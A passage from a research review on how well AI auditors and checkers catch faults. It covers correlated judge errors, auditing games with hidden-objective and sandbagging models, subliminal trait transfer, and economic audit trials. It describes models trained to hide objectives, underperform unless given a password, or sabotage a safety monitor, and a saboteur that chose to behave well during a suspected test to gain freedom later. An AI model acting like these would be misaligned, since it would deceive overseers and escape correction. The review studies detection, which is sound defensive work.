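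Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the answers that 100 people had given, treating the people as interchangeable. The 5.79 effective votes in the main test are out of ten, which implies an average correlation of about 0.08. Errors could be much more correlated among auditors who trained together or relied on the same documents than among these randomly picked strangers. The right answer was also defined as the majority view of the same 100 people. Low correlation isn't always a sign of insight, since people who make careless mistakes at random will also have nearly independent errors.

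### Finding shared errors without the right answers

Researchers can calculate these correlations only because they know the right answers, which auditors of a new AI system usually don't. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much shared error their method of paired opposite claims can detect without those answers. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five sets of claims with known answers. This gave 498 combinations of two models and one dataset. They used the known answers afterwards to check the method.

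One pair consisted of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. The consistency floor is the proportion of pairs in which this happens. The rate of false agreement, where both models accept the same false claim, must be at least this high. In the earlier illustration of 100 pairs, the floor was 6% and the true rate of false agreement was 10%. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other calculation from the models' verdicts can guarantee a higher minimum without some assumption about which claims are true.

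The share of false agreement that the floor accounts for depends on how the checker works. When Gorbett and colleagues used each model's ordinary answers, the share was between 71% and 98%, depending on the dataset. However, the models tended to say yes to everything and so often contradicted themselves. After a correction for this tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. The floor works worst for the most self-consistent checkers, which are also the ones an auditor would most like to use.

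The hidden errors were common. On three of the datasets, after the same correction, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. The floor guaranteed only 2% to 11%. An auditor could still use it as a warning, since a high floor proves that two checkers share many errors, but they may also share many when the floor is low.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether checkers with white-box access share fewer errors. They trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate whether a claim is true. Pairs of models accepted 13.3% of false claims when judged by their answers, and 9.1% when judged by one type of probe. But the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from each checker being more accurate when it read the activations.

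### Why lower correlation helped so little

Using models from different families lowered the correlation between errors. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Two of the five families contained only one model each, and these models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixed pairs look worse. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without them. The table splits the joint errors for the first type of probe into those expected if errors were independent and the extra ones due to correlation.

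| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Joint errors if errors were independent | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Extra joint errors due to correlation | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| False agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Changing model families affects only the third row of the table. Each probe accepted about a fifth of the false claims, so two probes would both accept about 5% of them even if their errors were uncorrelated. The improvement from changing families, about one percentage point, disappeared when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

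At error rates this high, making the checkers more accurate can reduce shared errors as much as making them independent. Suppose two checkers each accept 21% of false claims and their errors correlate at 0.3. Both checkers will then accept 9.4% of false claims. Removing the correlation would reduce this to 4.4%, and halving both error rates would reduce it to 3.9%. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that more accurate checkers might also have more correlated errors, but even if the correlation rose to 0.5, halving the error rates would still reduce shared errors to 5.8%.

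Correlation matters more when checkers are already accurate. Two auditors who each miss 1% of faults would jointly miss only 0.01% if their errors were independent, but about 0.37% if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, so nearly all of their joint misses would come from correlation. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would cut joint misses by 27%, compared with the 9% reduction that Gorbett and colleagues measured. Their result is therefore a poor reason to give up on diversity among highly accurate auditors.

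False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual combinations of models and datasets, so an auditor could infer very little about two models' independence from whether they came from the same family. Someone choosing a second checker would do better to test each candidate on known faults and count how many faults both it and the first checker miss.

Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector to use the models' activations to identify false agreements. They scored it by how often it ranked a random false agreement as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector averaged 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on. On one dataset, reviewing the 10% of agreed claims it ranked most suspicious would have found 78% of the false agreements. On new datasets, its average score fell to about 0.65, and in some cases it did worse than guessing. Using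 only the better model's activations worked just as well as using both models'. A simpler method, which flagged agreed claims on which at least one probe had low confidence, scored 0.71 or 0.77 depending on the type of probe, and needed no examples of false agreement.

### A different kind of judge

All of these comparisons were between language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether a judge with a different design makes different mistakes. A decision model assigns a probability to each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas an LLM judge can reason before it gives a verdict. The study compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast, low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All of them marked essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against the same written criteria, making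 5,003 judgments that people had also made.

The LLM judges repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. They repeated 87% of Decider's, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive language models from the same three companies also repeated the errors.

A common way to save money is to have a cheap checker handle the easy cases and pass doubtful ones to a better checker. This can be more accurate than the better checker alone only if the cheap one is right in some cases where the better one is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found that it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they used the right answers to choose which cases to pass on. It did save money, since the LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models.

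Some of these shared errors may come from gaps in the written criteria rather than from mistakes in applying them. On scales such as essay quality, Jev and the LLM judges mostly gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed conventions that the criteria didn't mention. That would still be a problem for auditing, because auditors who all apply the same incomplete standard will agree with one another and miss whatever it leaves out.

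### From test questions to audits

Much of this evidence concerns majority votes, but a group of auditors can also be used to flag items for investigation. At least one of Kohli's nine judges was right on 949 of the 1,000 items, although the majority was right on only 720. A lone correct answer is useful only if someone investigates the disagreement. The judges disagreed on 681 items, including about 251 of the 280 that the majority got wrong. A person who examined every disagreement and always reached the right answer would therefore correct about 90% of the panel's errors, but would have to examine 68% of the items. They would miss the other 29 or so errors because the judges were unanimous on those items.

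Those numbers come from unusually ambiguous questions. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the overlap, because even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Some audit questions have a definite answer, such as whether a dataset includes a particular file, but others may not, such as whether a model's refusal was reasonable.

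Many of the models that Kim and colleagues and Kohli tested are now well behind the best available, and Gorbett and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it. Newer models would probably make fewer errors on the same questions, but there is less reason to expect their remaining errors to be independent. Agreement on wrong answers rose with accuracy in Kim and colleagues' data, and the newer models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study also repeated each other's mistakes.

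A bigger difference is that all the checkers in these experiments received the same question and information, whereas auditors have to decide where to look. One may search the training data while another attacks the model's safeguards, so their misses could overlap less than those of nine judges reading the same two sentences. Their misses could also overlap more, if the auditee gives every auditor the same incomplete documents. None of these experiments let checkers choose their own evidence, so they can't show which effect would be larger.

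Ordinary testing also cannot confirm that a group of checkers will almost never all miss the same fault. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures in software that must almost never fail. A similar limit applies to auditors. To show with 95% confidence that two auditors both miss fewer than one fault in 1,000, someone would have to give them about 3,000 known faults and find that they never both missed the same one. The result would hold only for faults like those in the test.

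## Experiments: what auditors can find in data, models and decisions

Auditors in an auditing game decide for themselves where to look, unlike the AI judges that all read the same two sentences. One group of researchers trains a model with a known fault, and other people investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. The organisers know the fault, so they can tell who found it and which kinds of access and tools helped.

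### A hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a language model with a hidden objective. Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit these biases instead of serving its users. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marks and colleagues produced an extreme case. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 such biases, including higher scores for answers that end with film recommendations, and then trained it to exploit the biases and conceal its objective.

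Three of the four teams uncovered the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. The fourth team had neither the data nor the weights, so the game doesn't show how a team with only the weights would have done. Searching the data may also be less productive in a real audit, because developers don't normally train a model on documents that explain its hidden objective.

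Black-box auditors might still have found it with different prompts. When Marks and colleagues made the model write the user's next message instead of its own, its output revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of attempts. When they had it continue a text about an AI assistant with strange habits, the rate was 11.4%. At that rate, 20 attempts have a 91% chance of producing at least one clue. But both methods almost always failed on the copy that Sheshadri and colleagues built from Llama 3.3 and trained not to reveal its biases.

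### Automated auditors

Researchers can repeat an audit with AI agents as often as they like, because the agents can start afresh each time, whereas human teams know the answer after playing a game once. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model. The agent solved the same game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses.

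Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. But only four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the many runs probably repeated one another's mistakes, or found right answers that the combining step failed to pick out.

Anthropic also built two agents for other tasks. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations at once and surfaced seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

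In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a wider range of faults. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appeared in four models, one for each combination of two methods of instilling it and two methods of training the model not to confess. The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

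The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Success also depended on how the target was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, compared with 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these a fault in a real frontier model would resemble.

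White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, partly because the agent used its tools poorly. The agent never tried the simpler version of the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. One target model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. A white-box tool pointed to activity related to competitive-programming tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Deeper access is therefore not enough if auditors can't interpret what they see.

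Reading another auditor's results could also narrow the search. When the agent received summaries from Petri, a separate automated auditor, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 on its own. But it identified a model's hidden concern for animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 on its own. With the summaries, the agent questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test Petri's hypotheses. Auditors who want to find different faults may therefore do better to search first and compare results afterwards.

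Some behaviours are rare. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) used an automated auditor to try to reproduce each of four steps in the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI's agents carried out. One step needed far more attempts than the others, which suggests that an auditor with more computing power can bring out a wider range of misbehaviour. The auditor had an advantage, though, because it started with a description of each behaviour.

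*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test for a suspected behaviour without knowing what triggers it. The auditor uses examples of the behaviour to train only 3% to 25% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model. This can distinguish a model that already has the behaviour from one that doesn't, even when the two look identical in ordinary tests. It worked on models with implanted behaviours and on some whose behaviours nobody had implanted. The auditor still has to suspect the behaviour and be able to train the model, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

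### Sandbagging, false alarms and lost evidence

Every model in these benchmarks had a fault, so auditors faced no penalty for being too suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models without faults. The red team prepared two models that underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three that always performed as well as they could. It gave some models quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

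After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, fewer than the 2.5 expected from coin tosses. White-box probes of the activations correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to the odd habits in sound models, so the auditors had trouble trusting them.

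The most useful result was that training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. This training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so it could not reliably distinguish the two. But an auditor checking whether a model can write attack code needs to measure its ability more than to explain an earlier low score. Models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals may be harder to restore than these password-locked ones.

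An auditor can also collect the right evidence and then lose it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who read the most suspicious ones correctly identified all five models within two hours.

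The automated auditor alone found only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it combined thousands of these notes into averages and a summary. Majority voting discards lone warnings in much the same way. The saboteurs were also harder to spot because the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The saboteurs' average scores would have stood out against those of the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

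### What access, data and computing power are worth

Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They used small neural networks as the auditors' probes and jointly varied how much of the model's internal activity the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many parameters it used. They then drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits, which show how much of one resource can replace another. More queries can make up for shallow access if a curve joins a point with deep access and few queries to one with shallow access and many queries; otherwise, no number of queries will be enough.

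| Audit task | Effect of more internal access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | Small | Large | Large |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | Largest | Moderate, up to about 100 queries per model | Small |
| Detect lies by a language model | Largest, mostly from the first internal layer shown | Large without internal access, smaller with it | Small |

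Deeper access reduced the error in the fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. A fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it without deeper access.

Goyal and colleagues measured how well probes could tell manipulated answers from honest ones, using the same scale as Gorbett and colleagues' detector, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe given only the model's predictions stayed at about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the result by 0.08, and adding all the internal layers raised it by roughly another 0.11.

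For lies, 3,000 transcripts without internal access gave a score of 0.90 on average, while 100 transcripts with one internal layer gave 0.92. Access to one layer therefore raised the score more than using thirty times as many transcripts. Using 3,000 transcripts with one layer gave 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Mistral was the exception among the four language models, because more transcripts could make up for its missing layers.

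These results bear on whether a company should give a few auditors deep access or many auditors limited access. Many outsiders could estimate a fairness gap well by pooling their queries. But a thousand auditors who see only predictions would still have to guess whether someone had swapped the answers. For lie detection, a company might get most of the benefit by showing many auditors a single layer of the model, which would expose less than sharing the weights.

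The exchange rates may not hold outside these tests. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, and each curve used the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the results look better than those of a typical audit. Lie detectors with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds. Training on more transcripts often made them worse at recognising new kinds. If many auditors trained their detectors on the same collection of lies, the detectors could all miss the same unfamiliar kind.

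### Several auditors questioning one system

*Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (De Vos et al., 2024) studied auditors who each check the same decision-making system for a different attribute, such as sex or age. Auditors who shared the answers they collected generally got more accurate estimates than auditors who worked alone. Planning the queries together in advance sometimes made the estimates worse. On real datasets, sharing without planning was about as accurate as the best joint plan.

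Planning queries together can make auditors' estimates less accurate. Suppose that five auditors each study a different characteristic that 10% of people have, and each can make 200 queries. An auditor working alone could ask about 100 people with the characteristic and 100 without it. If all five choose people at random and pool their 1,000 answers, the typical sampling error of each estimate is 25% smaller than for an auditor working alone. But if they agree to cover all 32 combinations of the five characteristics equally, then weight the answers to match the population, the typical error is 20% larger than when working alone, even with five times as many answers. This happens because about 81% of the queries go to people with two or more of the characteristics, who make up only 8% of the population. These figures assume that the characteristics are unrelated and that answers vary equally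 within each combination.

Agreeing on which attributes to cover is a different kind of coordination. It would stop five auditors from all checking for sex discrimination while nobody checks for age discrimination.

### Data that carry a trait without mentioning it

Auditors who read training data look for harmful or biased content. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a dataset can change a model's behaviour without containing any such content, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment, in which a "teacher" model was told that it loved owls and then generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers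 trained to be broadly harmful also passed on their harmful behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could do the same. Their teacher model preferred dolphins and paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects. An LLM judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a second judge rejected only about 2% of the rest. Student models trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than students trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The effect was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect varied between animals and was not statistically significant for owls.

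Five auditors reading these sentences would probably all have approved them. The paraphrases were faithful, so the judges weren't careless. The trait seems to spread through small statistical patterns in wording or numbers, which a reader checking for meaning would not notice. Cryptographic commitments to the data wouldn't help by themselves, since they would only confirm that the developer had used exactly these sentences.

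Auditors could instead find out which model generated the data and test that model for unwanted traits. This matters most when that model (the teacher) and the model trained on its data (the student) started from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues argued that training such a student to imitate the teacher's outputs, even on unrelated material, moves its weights toward the teacher's. In their experiments, traits did not transfer between models that started from different weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that transfer requires the same initial weights.

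In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on numbers generated by teacher models that preferred a particular animal. They counted how many students came to prefer that animal more than any student in a control group did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
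|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually weak, but all these results were well above chance, and the largest rise in the third row was 61 points. Students from the same model as the teacher had no consistent advantage in another common form of training, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. An auditor who read only the text would see the student's own writing but not the probabilities that carried the trait.

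Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on (LoRA). Tang and colleagues got the effect with full training, though in a much smaller model. The effect can also depend on the prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the standing instructions used in training, but in only 13% without any. Auditors of the finished model could therefore miss the trait too, if they all tested it without the instructions that customers' versions use.

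An auditor might catch some cases by comparing how often the teacher used each number with how often an untouched copy of the model does. In the Pythia models, artificial sequences that copied only the teacher's frequencies still produced 40% to 92% of the effect. In OLMo models, though, such sequences produced only 5% to 36%, and the auditor couldn't tell from unusual frequencies which trait the data carried. Many existing defences also need someone to know the trait first. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a defence that uses several datasets for the same task and keeps a trait from showing in a model's answers if only a minority of the datasets carry it. This defence could fail if one model had generated most of the datasets.

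### Models that suspect an audit

Behavioural tests are informative only if a model acts in them as it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In one test, a supposed employee pressed a saboteur model from Treutlein and colleagues' game to release another AI model without authorisation. In its reasoning, the saboteur wrote that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, that this might be a test, and that refusing might win it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour. Here the written reasoning revealed the model's goal, but a model that didn't write down such thoughts would leave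 less evidence.

If a model behaves well whenever it identifies a conversation as a possible test, auditors who use recognisable tests can all miss the same misbehaviour, even if they have different employers, methods and training. Suppose a model would misbehave in 1% of situations, but never when it identifies a possible test. If it identified none of the test conversations, 2,100 of them would almost certainly reveal the problem. If it identified 96% of them, the chance of finding the problem would fall to 57%, and at 99.9% it would fall to 2%. Five auditors running 2,100 conversations each would raise that last figure only to about 10%.

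The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because of its suspicions, or that it had anything to hide. Considering that something might be a test is also weaker than believing it is one. How reassuring good test results are depends largely on how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If it has the thought in 90% of real tasks, the thought barely helps it tell tests from real use, and a model that behaved well whenever it had the thought would behave well most of the time. If it almost never has the thought in real tasks, good test results are much less reassuring.

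Auditors could measure this by comparing the model's reasoning and behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use. However, any harm shown in those records will have happened before auditors read them.

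## Trials: how auditors are paid, assigned and held responsible

In 2009, economists and the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat began a two-year trial to test whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them. The theory of auditors' incentives predicts that they should. The economists and the regulator also measured how much more honest the reports became and whether the companies then behaved better.

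### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the ordinary audit system worked. Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's water and air pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, but hardly anyone checked. Measuring everything cost about $800 at a typical textile plant. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, and auditors and plants said a report could be bought for $200 to $300, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

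The trial covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new arrangement and left the other 240 under the old one. They assigned each plant in the new arrangement an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

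Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated the measurements at plants under the old arrangement. The table compares the results. The last two rows are for airborne particles, and "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of readings reported as within the limit over the share found by re-measurement | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
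| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to re-measurement | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the fall was not simply the result of better auditors moving to the new arrangement.

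Auditors announced their visits under both arrangements, so a plant could have run its filters only for the visits, much as an AI model may behave well when its input looks like a test. This, rather than lying, could explain some of the gap between audits and re-measurements. But it doesn't explain why so many readings landed just under the limit, or why the gap shrank so much under the new arrangement.

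Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues trace this to the regulator's penalties, since more accurate audits changed behaviour where a bad report was likely to be punished severely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases in which a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

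### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new arrangement got random assignment, central payment and re-measurement together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Testing them separately would have needed far more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of these measures would work alone. An auditor who was paid more but not checked could keep the money and go on inventing readings, and one who was checked but still depended on the plant for work would have a reason to stay lenient.

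Only the bonus started at a different time from the rest of the new arrangement. When it began, reported pollution under the new arrangement rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that the bonus helped. This comparison isn't randomised, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise.

The bonus can't be the whole explanation. Auditors had already reported more pollution in the first year, when accuracy didn't affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues also estimate that an auditor who had been making up readings would have had to spend about $520 more per plant to do the work properly, but could gain at most $350 from the bonus. An auditor who cared only about that year's income would have kept making up readings. Those who did the work properly may have feared losing future assignments or their certificate.

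A reform in Italy gives some evidence about random assignment without Gujarat's re-measurements or accuracy bonus. Mayors used to choose the professionals who audited their municipality's budget. Under a 2011 law, a random draw replaced the mayor's choice as each auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared municipalities that changed early with those still waiting. Net budget surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mostly because municipalities collected more property tax.

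The draw also brought in many new auditors, who accounted for most of the effect in small municipalities. But new auditors don't explain the whole effect, because large municipalities could receive only experienced auditors and their finances still improved considerably. Vannutelli measured public finances, not the accuracy of audits, and these auditors also advised on the budget. In another version of the study, Vannutelli reports that finances improved more where auditors had more expertise, which supports limiting random assignment to auditors with the right expertise.

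The evidence on payment is less direct. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did poorer work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. Vehicle-testing stations with more to sell to motorists were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed. An AI auditor who is paid a fixed fee from a central pool but hopes for consulting work from the developer being audited would face a similar temptation.

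### Re-measuring an AI audit

Gujarat's re-measurements worked because the colleges could repeat a reading at the same place with the same standard method. A second auditor can repeat some AI audits almost as closely, for example by rerunning a benchmark on a fixed version of a model or re-estimating how differently a lending system treats men and women. The second measurement may cost less than in Gujarat because nobody has to visit a factory.

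A judgement about whether a model has a hidden objective is much harder to check with a second measurement. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game misjudged most of the models. If a second team had contradicted them, an overseer could not have told which team was right, let alone whether either had been careless. Paying auditors to match the second team could teach them to guess that team's answer.

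Re-measurement also catches fewer lazy auditors when faults are rare. In Gujarat, about 44% of the re-measured readings at plants under the old arrangement were over the limit, so an auditor who passed everything without looking would have been wrong that often. If only 1% of AI systems had the fault in question, such an auditor would be wrong on one check in 100, which at Gujarat's rate of checking means one contradiction in 500 audits. Planted faults can partly make up for this by giving lazy auditors more faults to miss.

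Repeating a measurement with the same method can't reveal an error in the method. The colleges used the same technology and procedures as the auditors, which made dishonesty easier to detect, but if the standard procedure had missed a pollutant, both would have missed it. The trial is therefore good evidence that how auditors are paid and assigned affects their honesty, but it provides little evidence about errors that auditors share.

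### Two firms auditing one company

In Gujarat, one auditor at a time worked at each plant. Some countries have long required two audit firms for the same company. France introduced this rule for listed companies in 1966 in response to serious deficiencies in company audits, according to *Joint Audit in France* (2022), a note from H3C, the country's audit regulator. Denmark had a similar rule from 1930 until 2005.

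*Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) defines a joint audit as one in which two or more independent auditors plan together, divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single report, for which they are jointly liable. In a double audit, by contrast, each firm does all the work. Much of the material in a joint audit is therefore examined in full by one firm, while another only reviews that firm's work.

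Research has not found that joint audits clearly improve quality. Most studies measure quality indirectly. A company's profits include estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills, and managers can skew these to make the results look better. Researchers calculate how large the adjustments from such estimates would normally be and treat the unexplained remainder, called abnormal accruals, as a sign of weak auditing. In *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) studied listed Danish companies from 2002 to 2010 and found that joint audits cost more but had no significant association with abnormal accruals.

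Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues found similar accruals in large French companies and their European peers. The French companies may have done worse on another measure, the likelihood of only just beating an earnings target. But Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues cite Swedish research in which companies that chose to have two auditors had lower abnormal accruals and better credit ratings. The International Federation of Accountants calls the evidence inconclusive in *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*.

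None of these comparisons is randomised. Companies that volunteer for a second auditor may already have been more careful, and France differs from its neighbours in other ways, including a fixed six-year term for auditors. Researchers can compare Denmark before and after it abolished mandatory joint audits, but *Abolition of mandated joint‐audit requirements* (2023) points out that Denmark was, until recently, the only country to have done so. Abnormal accruals are also a crude measure, because the average would hardly change if a second firm found a serious fraud at one company in a thousand.

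Some second auditors appear to have done little. In Denmark, one firm often billed more than 80% of the fee. In France, a 1993 report found that the two auditors belonged to the same network at about a fifth of the 100 largest companies. An overseer who only counted signatures would have missed this, because each company still had two auditors. The profession banned such pairings the same year.

The model in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* shows how relying on the other firm could cancel out the benefit of a second auditor. In the model, two large firms together produce evidence no more precise than one large firm alone, and a large firm paired with a small one produces less precise evidence than that. Dividing the work evenly, as French professional standards require, may not solve this. *Joint Audits* (2018) found that in France a more even division went with lower quality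 and higher fees. One possible reason is that both firms are more likely to miss a problem when each does half the work than when one does most of it. But companies and auditors had chosen these divisions themselves, so the division may not have caused the differences in quality and fees.

For AI, this is a warning about dividing one audit between two firms that then sign one report. It isn't strong evidence against having each auditor search the whole system and publish separately, because joint audits don't work that way. France's audit market is less concentrated than those of other European countries, and Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues think joint audits may also help smaller firms keep a share of it. AI auditing has few specialist organisations, so giving newer ones a secondary role could leave more auditors to choose from later.

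### Changing the auditor

Rotation, which replaces the auditor after a set period, is meant to stop auditors from growing too close to those they audit. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors were more lenient towards places they had inspected before.

The evidence that compulsory rotation helps is mixed. In one study that Raji and colleagues describe, changing the lead partner on a company's audit brought few benefits overall, but companies corrected more of their past accounts in the following two years. A new auditor may notice things a predecessor had stopped questioning, but also has to learn the company from the beginning. On a large technology platform, just understanding how the data fit together could take a long time.

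Rotating auditors wasn't enough in Gujarat, where false reports were common even though the old rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant more than three years in a row. The next auditor also needed the plant's business, and an auditor known for leniency could find another client.

Vannutelli's results suggest that an auditor's hope of reappointment can do more harm than familiarity with the municipality. Before the reform, an Italian mayor could reappoint an auditor once. The reform, which assigned auditors at random, improved finances more where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could still be reappointed than where the auditor was in a second term and knew the municipality better. Vannutelli treats this evidence as only suggestive. If the same holds for AI, giving auditors one long, non-renewable term might be better than giving them a short term that the developer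 can extend.

A group of auditors can also rotate without losing all its knowledge at once. South African law requires companies with several auditors to make sure the auditors don't all leave in the same year. Staggering AI auditors' terms this way would bring in new auditors regularly while keeping someone who knew the system.

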